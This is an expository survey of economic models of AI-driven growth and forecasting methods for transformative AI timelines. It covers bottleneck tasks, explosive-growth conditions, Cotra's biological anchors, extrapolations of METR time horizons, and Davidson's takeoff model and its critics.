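Growth theorists say that growth explodes, or reaches a singularity, when a model's output becomes infinite by a definite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the result indicates that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Others call growth explosive when it is only about ten times as fast as today's.

By the stricter definition, even near-complete automation need not cause an explosion. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, as in Korinek and Suh's endless-tail scenario. Growth is steady even as the automation share approaches 100%, and in their example workers still receive about two thirds of all income. Growth is steady because, by the table's formula with σ = 1/3, output rises 2.8-fold each time the share of tasks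 left to people halves, and the halvings come at regular intervals. At Korinek and Suh's pace of about one halving every 69 years, growth would be about 1.5% a year. If a halving took one year instead, output would rise 2.8-fold every year, but growth would not accelerate.

Full automation removes this limit because an economy can use its profits to build more machines, whereas it can't quickly produce more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would have dramatic effects even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines.

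Automating research as well creates a stronger feedback loop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* explains this through returns to scale. If an economy doubles its machines and workers, it can produce twice as much with its existing ideas. It also has twice as many researchers improving those ideas, so output eventually more than doubles. In modern economies, the population has never grown as fast as output. If AI can replace people, the economy can spend its extra output on more AI researchers, and each doubling of output can take less time than the last. If doublings took sixteen years, then eight, then four, and so on, they would all be complete within 32 years.

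In Aghion and colleagues' framework, an explosion of this kind is possible if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas. Until then, weak links in research can prevent it. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up further automation, and they also find that growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth that is easier to meet. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that the result holds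 despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

In the CES formula, automating tasks fast enough can overcome a bottleneck. Suppose the share of tasks left to people halves in eight years, halves again in four, then in two, and so on, while the supply of AI keeps up. People still do some tasks until year sixteen, but output grows without limit as that date approaches. In this simple case, "fast enough" means that the human share reaches zero by a definite date. The disagreement with Aghion and colleagues is then more about whether automation of the last tasks will speed up or slow down than about whether bottlenecks matter.

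Restrepo's model also lets AI do all scientific work, but it has no singularity. If computing power grows at a rate g, output grows in the long run at

g × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With computing power growing by 20% a year and β = 2, output grows by 30% a year. That is extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but it is constant. The reason is that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Davidson and colleagues let the extra output finance more research. Thompson and colleagues criticize Restrepo's assumption and ask for models that explain how computing power grows. But they also doubt that it can keep its historical pace, since chipmakers are approaching atomic-scale limits.

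For research that AI has only partly automated, β determines how long a speedup lasts. In Restrepo's equation, if AI permanently raises research effort 32-fold, technology at first improves 32 times as fast. The pace then declines as the easier ideas run out, and with β = 1 it returns to its original rate once technology is 32 times as productive. A lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep rising.

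More research effort also doesn't guarantee bigger discoveries. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is easier, and combining distant ones, which is more profitable if it works. At low levels of automation, AI leads firms to attempt more distant combinations. Past a certain level the effect can reverse, because competitors also innovate faster and a breakthrough has less time to earn money before a newer one replaces it. In some of the simulations, knowledge grows more slowly as a result, even though innovations arrive more often.

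### Work that growth can do without

All of these results depend on what the remaining tasks are. Restrepo calls a type of work a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks may include energy production, logistics, science and national security, and that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

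This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the one used so far. Every task in a CES function meets it, because a task in fixed supply keeps becoming more valuable as everything else grows. This is true even when σ is above 1 and no task can cap output. CES formulas therefore cannot represent supplementary work.

Restrepo proves that if AGI exists and computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Leaving an essential task to a fixed number of people while everything else expanded would waste resources. People may keep some supplementary tasks, but those do not slow growth. Output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, or faster if AI also does science.

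The same automation share can therefore have very different effects. If AI does 90% of tasks and σ is 1/3, output can rise at most 32-fold when the other 10% are bottlenecks that only people can do, but it can rise without limit when they are all supplementary. Thompson and colleagues propose a weaker economic definition of AGI as AI that can do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, even if it can't do all of them. AI could meet that definition without replacing athletes, whose audiences value human effort.

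Some bottlenecks to growth might remain even with AGI. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter how much labour AI replaces. And as people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare and education, so work that hardly matters to growth today may matter more later.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) applies the framework to physical work. Moravec's paradox is that machines tend to struggle with what people find easy, as already seen with walking and arithmetic. Restrepo's model allows some tasks to need far more computation than others, as long as the amount is finite. Bara considers what happens if some essential physical task needs infinite computation, or if total computing power stops growing. In both cases people keep doing physical work, and in the first they keep a constant share of income.

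Bara's example has one cognitive task and one physical task, each contributing half of output. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP in the cognitive task and 10²¹ in the physical one. Computing power starts at 10²² FLOP a year and grows by about 22% annually, so it is sufficient for the cognitive task after 11.5 years and for the physical task after 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income.

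Those dates are not reliable. The starting figure matches Bara's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity per second, but the example treats it as the capacity for a whole year. With a full year's computation, the cognitive task would be automatable from the start and the physical one after about six years. The example also assumes a workforce of only about half a million people. Its result for growth is more robust. Because Bara sets σ to 1, output keeps rising even if people do all the physical work forever. In that case, output grows half as fast as computing power if the workforce and its productivity do not grow. With σ below 1, output would eventually stop rising unless the amount of physical work increased.

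### What the algebra leaves open

The formulas' results are very sensitive to small differences in σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. They cite a review of many studies that supports that value, and newer studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. At 90% automation with full reallocation, the gain is 27-fold at σ = 0.3, 100-fold at 0.5 and more than 2,000-fold at 0.7.

All of these studies estimate how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms that acquire more capital can also change which tasks machines do, which makes substitution look easier than it is between tasks. The estimates also describe whole economies or industries, so they give little guidance on how well, say, more simulations can replace a laboratory experiment.

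The CES function also does not determine what counts as a task. AI that can analyse measurements but not take them does not automate any of lab work if lab work counts as one task. Counting analysis as a separate task raises the automation share, even though the AI's abilities are the same.

Modelers also choose how to represent new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo add new tasks to the list, whereas Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and count inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed partly because adding a new essential task can reduce output when σ is below 1.

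The formulas give the gain at each value of f but not when f will reach that value. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough about how automation advances to derive its pace, so they assume a path. At σ = 1/3 with full reallocation and plentiful AI, going from 90% to 99% automation raises output about 32-fold. Spread over fifty years, that is growth of about 7% a year, somewhat slower than China's during its fastest decades, but the same rise in one year would be unprecedented in economic history.

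## Simulations in which one threshold brings transformative AI

Threshold models predict a date only for full automation or something close to it. The earliest models compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. Moravec used this comparison to get his dates of 2010 and 2040, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kurzweil and Legg used it in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

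These estimates cover only the computation needed to run a mind. A computer as fast as the brain also needs the right program, and training one takes far more computation than running it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked when a project could afford to train a single transformative model, one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold.

### How much training

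Cotra's main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra estimated the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allowed ten times that for a machine. P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The fairly steady ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, with α around 0.8.

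H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how long the model must act before its developers can tell whether a small change to it helped. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company.

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which need about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Multiplying the horizon, the FLOP per subjective second and the number of data points gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price, and she was not surprised that nobody had paid for it.

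Her largest uncertainty was the horizon for a transformative model. Such a model would probably need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution took many generations, each lasting months or years, to produce that ability. But developers might shorten the horizon by giving feedback early or by building long plans out of short steps of reasoning.

Most work combines skills with different horizons, so H, the effective horizon, is an average. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

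Cotra used three ranges for the horizon and three other comparisons with biology, or *anchors*. She weighted each of the six by her probability that it describes the smallest training run that would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: computation by one brain up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
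| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution: computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft player AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of requirements between there and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

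### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then forecast how much computation a project could afford. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, describes the three trends she used. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

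The probability for each year is the share of the requirement distribution that a project could afford by then. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose a project can afford 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2025 and the threshold is 10³⁵. The gap is eight OOMs, so the crossing date is 2025 + 8/g, where g is the number of OOMs gained each year. An error of one OOM in the threshold moves the date by 1/g years.

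| Growth of effective compute | g | Crossing date | Shift for one OOM of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year | 0.25 | 2057 | 4 years |
| 2.5-fold | 0.4 | 2045 | 2.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 2039 | 1.8 years |
| Tenfold | 1 | 2033 | 1 year |

The threshold has less effect on the forecast date when growth is fast. Cotra's medians for the shortest and longest neural-network horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes seven years to cross at tenfold annual growth but more than seventeen at her own rate. Her rate falls to about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year once spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, so errors in the highest thresholds shift the date most.

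Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure but estimates the requirement by another method. With its default settings, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

### Time horizons as the rising quantity

A time horizon can replace effective compute in the same calculation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes this simple version before presenting its own more elaborate model. The forecaster extends the exponential trend in METR's measurements of AI coding, guesses the time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding, and finds the date when the trend reaches that horizon.

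From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. If it started at one hour and kept that pace, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in 4.3 years, a working year in 6.4 and ten working years in 8.3. Making the required horizon ten times longer adds nearly two years.

The extrapolation assumes that whatever drives the trend continues. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if compute grows more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute. Steady growth in experiments then produces steady growth in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows in proportion to compute. Because the time horizon has also grown steadily, it must be proportional to some fixed power of effective compute.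 This gives

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon also halves. When the model includes human researchers, that growth falls by about 45% instead.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the fixed power by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a common slope explained 91% of the variation within each model-and-benchmark group, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

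They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

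They estimate that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of about 0.45, so a tenfold longer horizon takes roughly 160 times as much effective compute. An error of one order of magnitude in the required horizon therefore produces an error of about 2.2 orders of magnitude in the compute threshold.

No benchmark shows how long a horizon is enough. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, gives the AI Futures team's guess that serious self-improvement requires a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. It warns that the matching figure on METR's scale could be very different. It also argues that a horizon of years isn't necessary, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces.

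The retrospective also treats METR's results as ruling out Cotra's shortest anchor, since AI already handles tasks much longer than a few seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback needed to train it. Cotra thought skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. A system that does week-long tasks after training mostly on short ones would be evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

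### The case for a threshold, and its record

A threshold model needs a starting point, a growth rate and a requirement, and forecasters can measure the first two. Epoch AI notes that compute has a standard unit, while data and algorithms do not. Compute is also a plausible bottleneck, because many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive. The model is somewhat less simple than it looks, though, since Cotra's requirement alone combines a brain estimate, a scaling law, a horizon and a set of personal weights.

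*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the method's track record "surprisingly good", mainly because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done better than their contemporaries would have. Outperforming contemporaries is a modest standard, Moravec's first date passed without AGI, and three forecasters using much the same method are a small sample. Still, they made their predictions decades before training runs were large enough to make such dates look reasonable.

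According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was right that more compute would keep improving AI, and roughly right about the growth in spending. But effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold she had expected. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year rather than 1.3 times. Cotra had started from a study of image classifiers and assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody could yet optimise for one directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of her forecasting model.

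If growth rates are constant, a gap that takes 30 years to close at 3.6-fold growth takes 16 years at 10.7-fold growth. This correction alone would therefore move her date from 2050 to about 2036. The retrospective's corrected date of 2030 comes from Tom Davidson's extension of the model, in which AI also speeds up its own development.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Forecasters can check a growth rate against new data every year, but they can't check the requirement until a system meets it. Accurate forecasts of compute are therefore only weak evidence that the threshold is right.

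Forecasters can disagree widely even about measurable inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) kept Cotra's requirements but ran her model with predictions from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was spending on training runs, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 in Cotra's forecast. The superforecasters had also predicted that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure already too low by 2023. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

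The superforecasters did not accept the model's structure either. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave less than 4% when asked directly.

Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a weaker use of the method while agreeing with most criticisms of its details. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a rough upper bound if cheaper routes exist. This answers critics who expect a new approach to AI to arrive first, but it gives little help in estimating how much earlier than that date transformative AI will arrive.

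### What one date leaves out

In a threshold model, AI has no effect until it crosses the threshold. Cotra expected that, in reality, short-horizon models would automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work before then, and suggested customer service, routine coding and repetitive factory tasks as candidates. But that work does not affect the date in her calculation, because spending, hardware and algorithms follow the same paths whether or not AI is already writing code and earning money.

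Leaving out AI's effect on the growth of effective compute can change the forecast a lot. In the worked example with g = 0.4, effective compute is halfway to the threshold in 2035. If AI then doubled the growth rate, the remaining four OOMs would take five years instead of ten, and effective compute would cross the threshold in 2040 instead of 2045. Davidson's extension was meant to add this kind of feedback, and according to Astral Codex Ten it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

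Cotra's probabilities rise smoothly over the century, but they describe uncertainty about one event, not a gradual spread of automation. She wrote that a model could bring about that event either by replacing people across much of the economy or by speeding up research so much that some other technology raised growth a few years later. A model might become able to do one of these many years before the other.

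Cotra acknowledged in her report that the model assumed a system with roughly the same balance of abilities as a person, and that developers might earlier build an unbalanced system that was transformative despite its weaknesses. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and understated them in the long term, when researchers would probably have found other routes. She judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out at the median, so she left it at 2050.

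Some of what Cotra treated as uncertainty about one threshold could instead be differences between tasks. She thought short horizons would probably be enough for answering customers' calls, while the hardest parts of science might need long ones. If both are true, the gap of seven OOMs between her short- and long-horizon medians partly represents a period in which AI takes over one kind of work after another, which would last seven years at tenfold annual growth.

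## Simulations in which rising compute automates tasks step by step

Cotra's model estimates when transformative AI will arrive but leaves out what AI does before then. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps her threshold and adds a curve below it, along which AI automates more tasks as effective compute rises. Some of these tasks are in AI research, so automating them makes effective compute rise faster.

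Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means profitably and within a year, and "automate" means that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since workers earn about half of the $100 trillion the world produces each year and AI could do a fifth of their work.

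### Distance divided by speed

The basic calculation estimates the time needed to cross the effective FLOP gap by dividing the gap by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take a ten-thousandth of that, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs). He considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. Effective compute equals software efficiency times computation per dollar times dollars spent.

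| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Four OOMs at 0.5 a year, from human investment alone | 8 years |
| Human investment alone, with more of its bottlenecks included | 12 years |
| The same, plus the effects of AI automation | 5 years |
| Median over many sets of inputs | 4 years |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

AI's own contribution shortens takeoff the most, from twelve years to five. The headline figure of three years is the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs, while the best-guess inputs give five. Random draws shorten takeoff partly because a large gap cannot be combined with a low requirement for AGI, which reduces the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

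The simulation, which Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model, works in a loop. Spending on chips and researchers improves hardware and algorithms, with diminishing returns. These improvements and the spending itself increase the effective compute of the largest training run, which the automation curve converts into the share of tasks AI can do. If there is enough computing power to run it, AI does those tasks, and the people who used to do them immediately move to the remaining ones. CES functions then calculate economic output and further progress in hardware and software from the work of people and AI. Higher output pays for more chips and researchers.

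Investors in the model "wake up" to AI's potential once it can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, and they then spend much more. Developers can also devote a larger fraction of the world's AI chips to a single training run. While that fraction is rising, human investment alone raises effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. This slows to about 0.4 once the fraction reaches its limit. If AGI is easy to develop, AI may cross the gap before developers reach that limit, which is one reason some of the simulated takeoffs last less than a year.

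### The curve in the code

Two inputs, the requirement for AGI and the gap, determine the whole automation curve. The code calls the requirement *top* and takes u to be the seventh root of the gap. It then divides top by powers of u:

- 50% of tasks need top/u⁴
- 20% need top/u⁷
- 10% need top/u^8.5
- 5% need top/u^9.5
- the easiest tasks need top/u^10.5

Because u⁷ equals the gap, the 20% point is always one gap below AGI. Between the listed points, the automation share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. At the best guess, u is about 3.7, and AI can do its first tasks at 10³⁰ effective FLOP, 20% of all tasks at 10³², and 50% at about 5 × 10³³.

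The curve becomes steeper as it rises. Near the bottom, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes about 9% of tasks newly automatable, compared with about 22% near the top. Automation would therefore speed up even if effective compute grew at a constant rate.

Little evidence supports the bottom of the curve. The formula makes the first fifth of tasks span half as many orders of magnitude as the other four fifths, whatever the size of the gap. Davidson seems to have chosen this partly for convenience, though he expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least as large as that from 20% to 100%.

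### Why a slower takeoff brings AGI forward

If the requirement for AGI stays the same but the gap widens, AI can do 20% of tasks with less effective compute, so takeoff starts earlier. Takeoff also lasts longer, but it still ends earlier because AI starts helping with research and attracting investment sooner. In the Full Takeoff Model, shortening takeoff by two years while keeping the difficulty of AGI fixed delays AGI by about three years.

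A simpler calculation gives the same numbers. Suppose AGI is ten OOMs away, and effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks and by 1 OOM a year afterwards. If the gap between 20% of tasks and AGI is four OOMs, the first six OOMs take 15 years and the last four take 4, so AGI arrives after 19 years. If the gap is two OOMs, the first eight take 20 years and the last two take 2, so AGI arrives after 22 years. The smaller gap makes takeoff two years shorter but delays AGI by three years.

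In this calculation, each year taken off takeoff delays AGI by

(later growth rate ÷ earlier growth rate) − 1

years, which here is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If partial automation did not speed up progress at all, the two rates would be equal and the size of the gap would not affect the date of AGI. The model's result thus depends on how strongly AI's early work feeds back into AI development.

It also depends somewhat on the convenient shape of the curve's lower end. Widening the gap by one order of magnitude (OOM) lowers the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks by one OOM, but it lowers the compute needed to automate 6%, the level that triggers the investment surge, by 1.3 OOMs.

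The model's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gives with the same distribution of requirements. The feedback explains only part of this difference. Davidson also allows more spending on the largest training run and lets developers compensate for a weaker model by running it longer on each problem. Davidson thought this use of spare computing power could by itself bring AGI forward by about five years.

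Thinking about feedback also changed Davidson's view of bottleneck tasks. If AI can do 90% of cognitive tasks, the other 10% may hold back output, as growth economists expect. But AI that capable would greatly speed up AI research and attract more investment, so Davidson expects AI to learn the remaining tasks before long. The argument is weaker if those tasks are physical or need data that research cannot produce quickly.

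### How wide the gap is

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on the report, calls the gap probably the model's most important input. Some of the evidence for a narrow gap comes from comparing brains. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have at most twice as long to learn, yet humans can do vastly more. People with larger brains also do somewhat better on IQ tests on average, although human brains differ far less in size than successive AI models do.

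Both comparisons place intelligence on a single dimension. Davidson points out that they ignore AI's comparative advantages, even though AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others, and that one-dimensional models like these predict a faster takeoff. If AI's strengths let it do 20% of tasks while it is still much less capable than people overall, automating the remaining 80% could take a long time.

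There are many reasons to expect AI to be better at some tasks than others. AI does well at tasks that resemble predicting the next word, have plenty of training data, or benefit from memorisation and constant attention. It also does well when checking an answer is easier than finding one, because developers can then generate training data easily and users can trust the results. Tasks are harder for AI when feedback takes months, when skills learned in simulation must work in the physical world, or when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Extrapolating the performance of GPT models suggested that some language benchmarks need about four orders of magnitude more training compute than others, and Davidson expected tasks across the whole economy to vary even more.

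In the *reviewer questions*, the reviewer rejects evidence from progress within a single field, because the computation that takes a Go program from beginner to champion does not indicate how much more computation AI needs for law than for Go. AI has already passed the whole human range in some fields without entering it in others. The reviewer suggests imagining a map of intellectual work on which area represents market size and height represents how hard the work is for AI compared with the people who do it for a living. The gap is the difference in height between the highest and lowest points.

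On this reasoning, the four-OOM gap between language benchmarks is a lower bound, because the benchmarks cover only a small part of the range of tasks. Davidson averages figures of this kind, whereas the reviewer would give more weight to the highest. Other differences between tasks could widen the gap. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned by playing a video game, used more than 10,000 times as much training compute as OpenAI's first GPT model, although the two had almost the same number of parameters. If the economy needs both the hardest tasks of AlphaStar's kind and the easiest of GPT's kind, the gap could exceed eight OOMs.

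The reviewer nevertheless thinks there is a good chance that takeoff will be faster than the model predicts. A new technique might suddenly let AI do tasks that gradual efficiency gains would never have made possible. The reviewer's example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reviewer also doubts that better algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. In one comparison of two neural-network designs, the newer one's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending that pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make the improvement about 150 times as large as a constant multiplier implies.

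Slow deployment could spread the effects of even a fast takeoff over more years. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but guessed that firms would need about ten to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. The lag should be shorter in AI research, where the developers are also the users. The *reviewer questions* add that growth can only head towards infinity if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, so a fixed delay would change the whole course of takeoff.

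### Harder last tasks, easier first ones

A critic who examined the code in 2023 found that the curve links the hardest tasks to the easiest in an odd way. For example, a forecaster might still think that scaled-up language models can do 20% of tasks, but now believe that the hardest tasks need much longer training by trial and error. The forecaster would then raise the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷ to keep the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP.

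| Share of tasks | Best guess | Harder AGI, original curve | Harder AGI, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10³⁰ | 10^28.5 | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10³⁵ | 10^36.7 |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |

In the original curve, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest tasks easier. The requirement for 6% of tasks falls by about one order of magnitude, and the investment surge comes about 2.5 years earlier, which is roughly how long effective compute takes to grow by that much at the model's initial pace. AI also reaches 20% of tasks sooner, although the requirement for 20% has not changed, because investors start spending earlier.

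The critic's alternative sets every requirement below 20% as a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement, and makes the 50% requirement a weighted average of those for 20% and 100%. It reproduces Davidson's curve at the best guess, but making the final tasks harder no longer raises the requirements for the first ones. In the example, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6 because more of the tasks have requirements near the top of the range.

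The two curves also give different results for a sudden breakthrough. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, and one technique then lets it do the rest. With the original curve, the investment surge comes three years later than in the best-guess scenario, and AGI arrives only a little over a year earlier. With the critic's curve, the timing of the surge does not change, and AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier.

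Davidson replied that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. That is reasonable if the spread in both ranges has the same cause, such as a general difference between machine and human minds. It is less convincing when the new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks, as in the example. Neither curve is based on measurements of actual tasks, so a forecast that changes a lot depending on which curve is used deserves little weight.

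The critic also objects to treating the result about slow takeoffs as a fact about the world. The result comes from changing only the gap, but whatever makes takeoff slow might change other inputs too. For example, if the later tasks are persistent bottlenecks, AI's work on the easy parts of research may be a poor substitute for human work on the hard parts. The critic widened the gap to 10⁷, made tasks harder to substitute (lowering ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25), and stopped developers from using extra running time to make up for less training. Takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later, although the requirement for AGI was the same.

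The critic raises a similar objection to Davidson's suggestion that takeoff will not exceed ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop, requiring perhaps 10³⁸ FLOP or more. A shortage of good data could slow the later stages and discourage investors even if the compute requirement were modest. Davidson replied that many forecasters have not thought through such cases in detail. The critic considers this a further reason for caution, since those forecasters may adopt the model's assumptions without noticing.

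A more basic difficulty is that the model automates the tasks people did in 2020, but automation may create new tasks that AI cannot yet do. Davidson proposed including these new tasks in the requirement for AGI. As the critic notes, the requirement would then depend on how the economy had changed by the time AGI arrived, and the forecaster would have to predict that change before running the model.

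### Digital workers in GATE

*GATE* adopts Davidson's idea of a gap but follows the automated work through to wages' worth of labour, investment and consumption across the world economy. Its curve is a single straight line. Below a starting level C₀ of effective compute, AI can do a fixed share f₀ of tasks. From there to the requirement for full automation, T, the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

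In GATE, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default. The gap covers 55% of the distance, in OOMs, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to T, so C₀ is about 10^30.6. Within the gap, each additional OOM of effective compute allows another 15% of tasks to be automated. GATE's gap starts where automation first rises above 10%, whereas Davidson's starts at 20%. Measured from 20%, GATE's gap is about 5.3 OOMs, wider than Davidson's four.

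The quantity C is the largest training run plus an allowance for extra running time. Using two more OOMs of compute to run an AI can replace one OOM of training, up to a limit of five OOMs. A system trained on 10³⁴ effective FLOP could therefore do even the hardest task, but running it would take 100,000 times the minimum compute. Further training would reduce that amount.

GATE measures AI's work in *digital workers*. The number assigned to a task is the computing power devoted to running AI on it, divided by the amount needed to match one person. By default, matching a person takes at least 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. GATE assumes that 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year was available for running AI in early 2025. That would supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only ten thousand for the hardest, even if AI had the training to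 do it. Two economies with the same share of tasks automated can therefore have very different amounts of AI labour.

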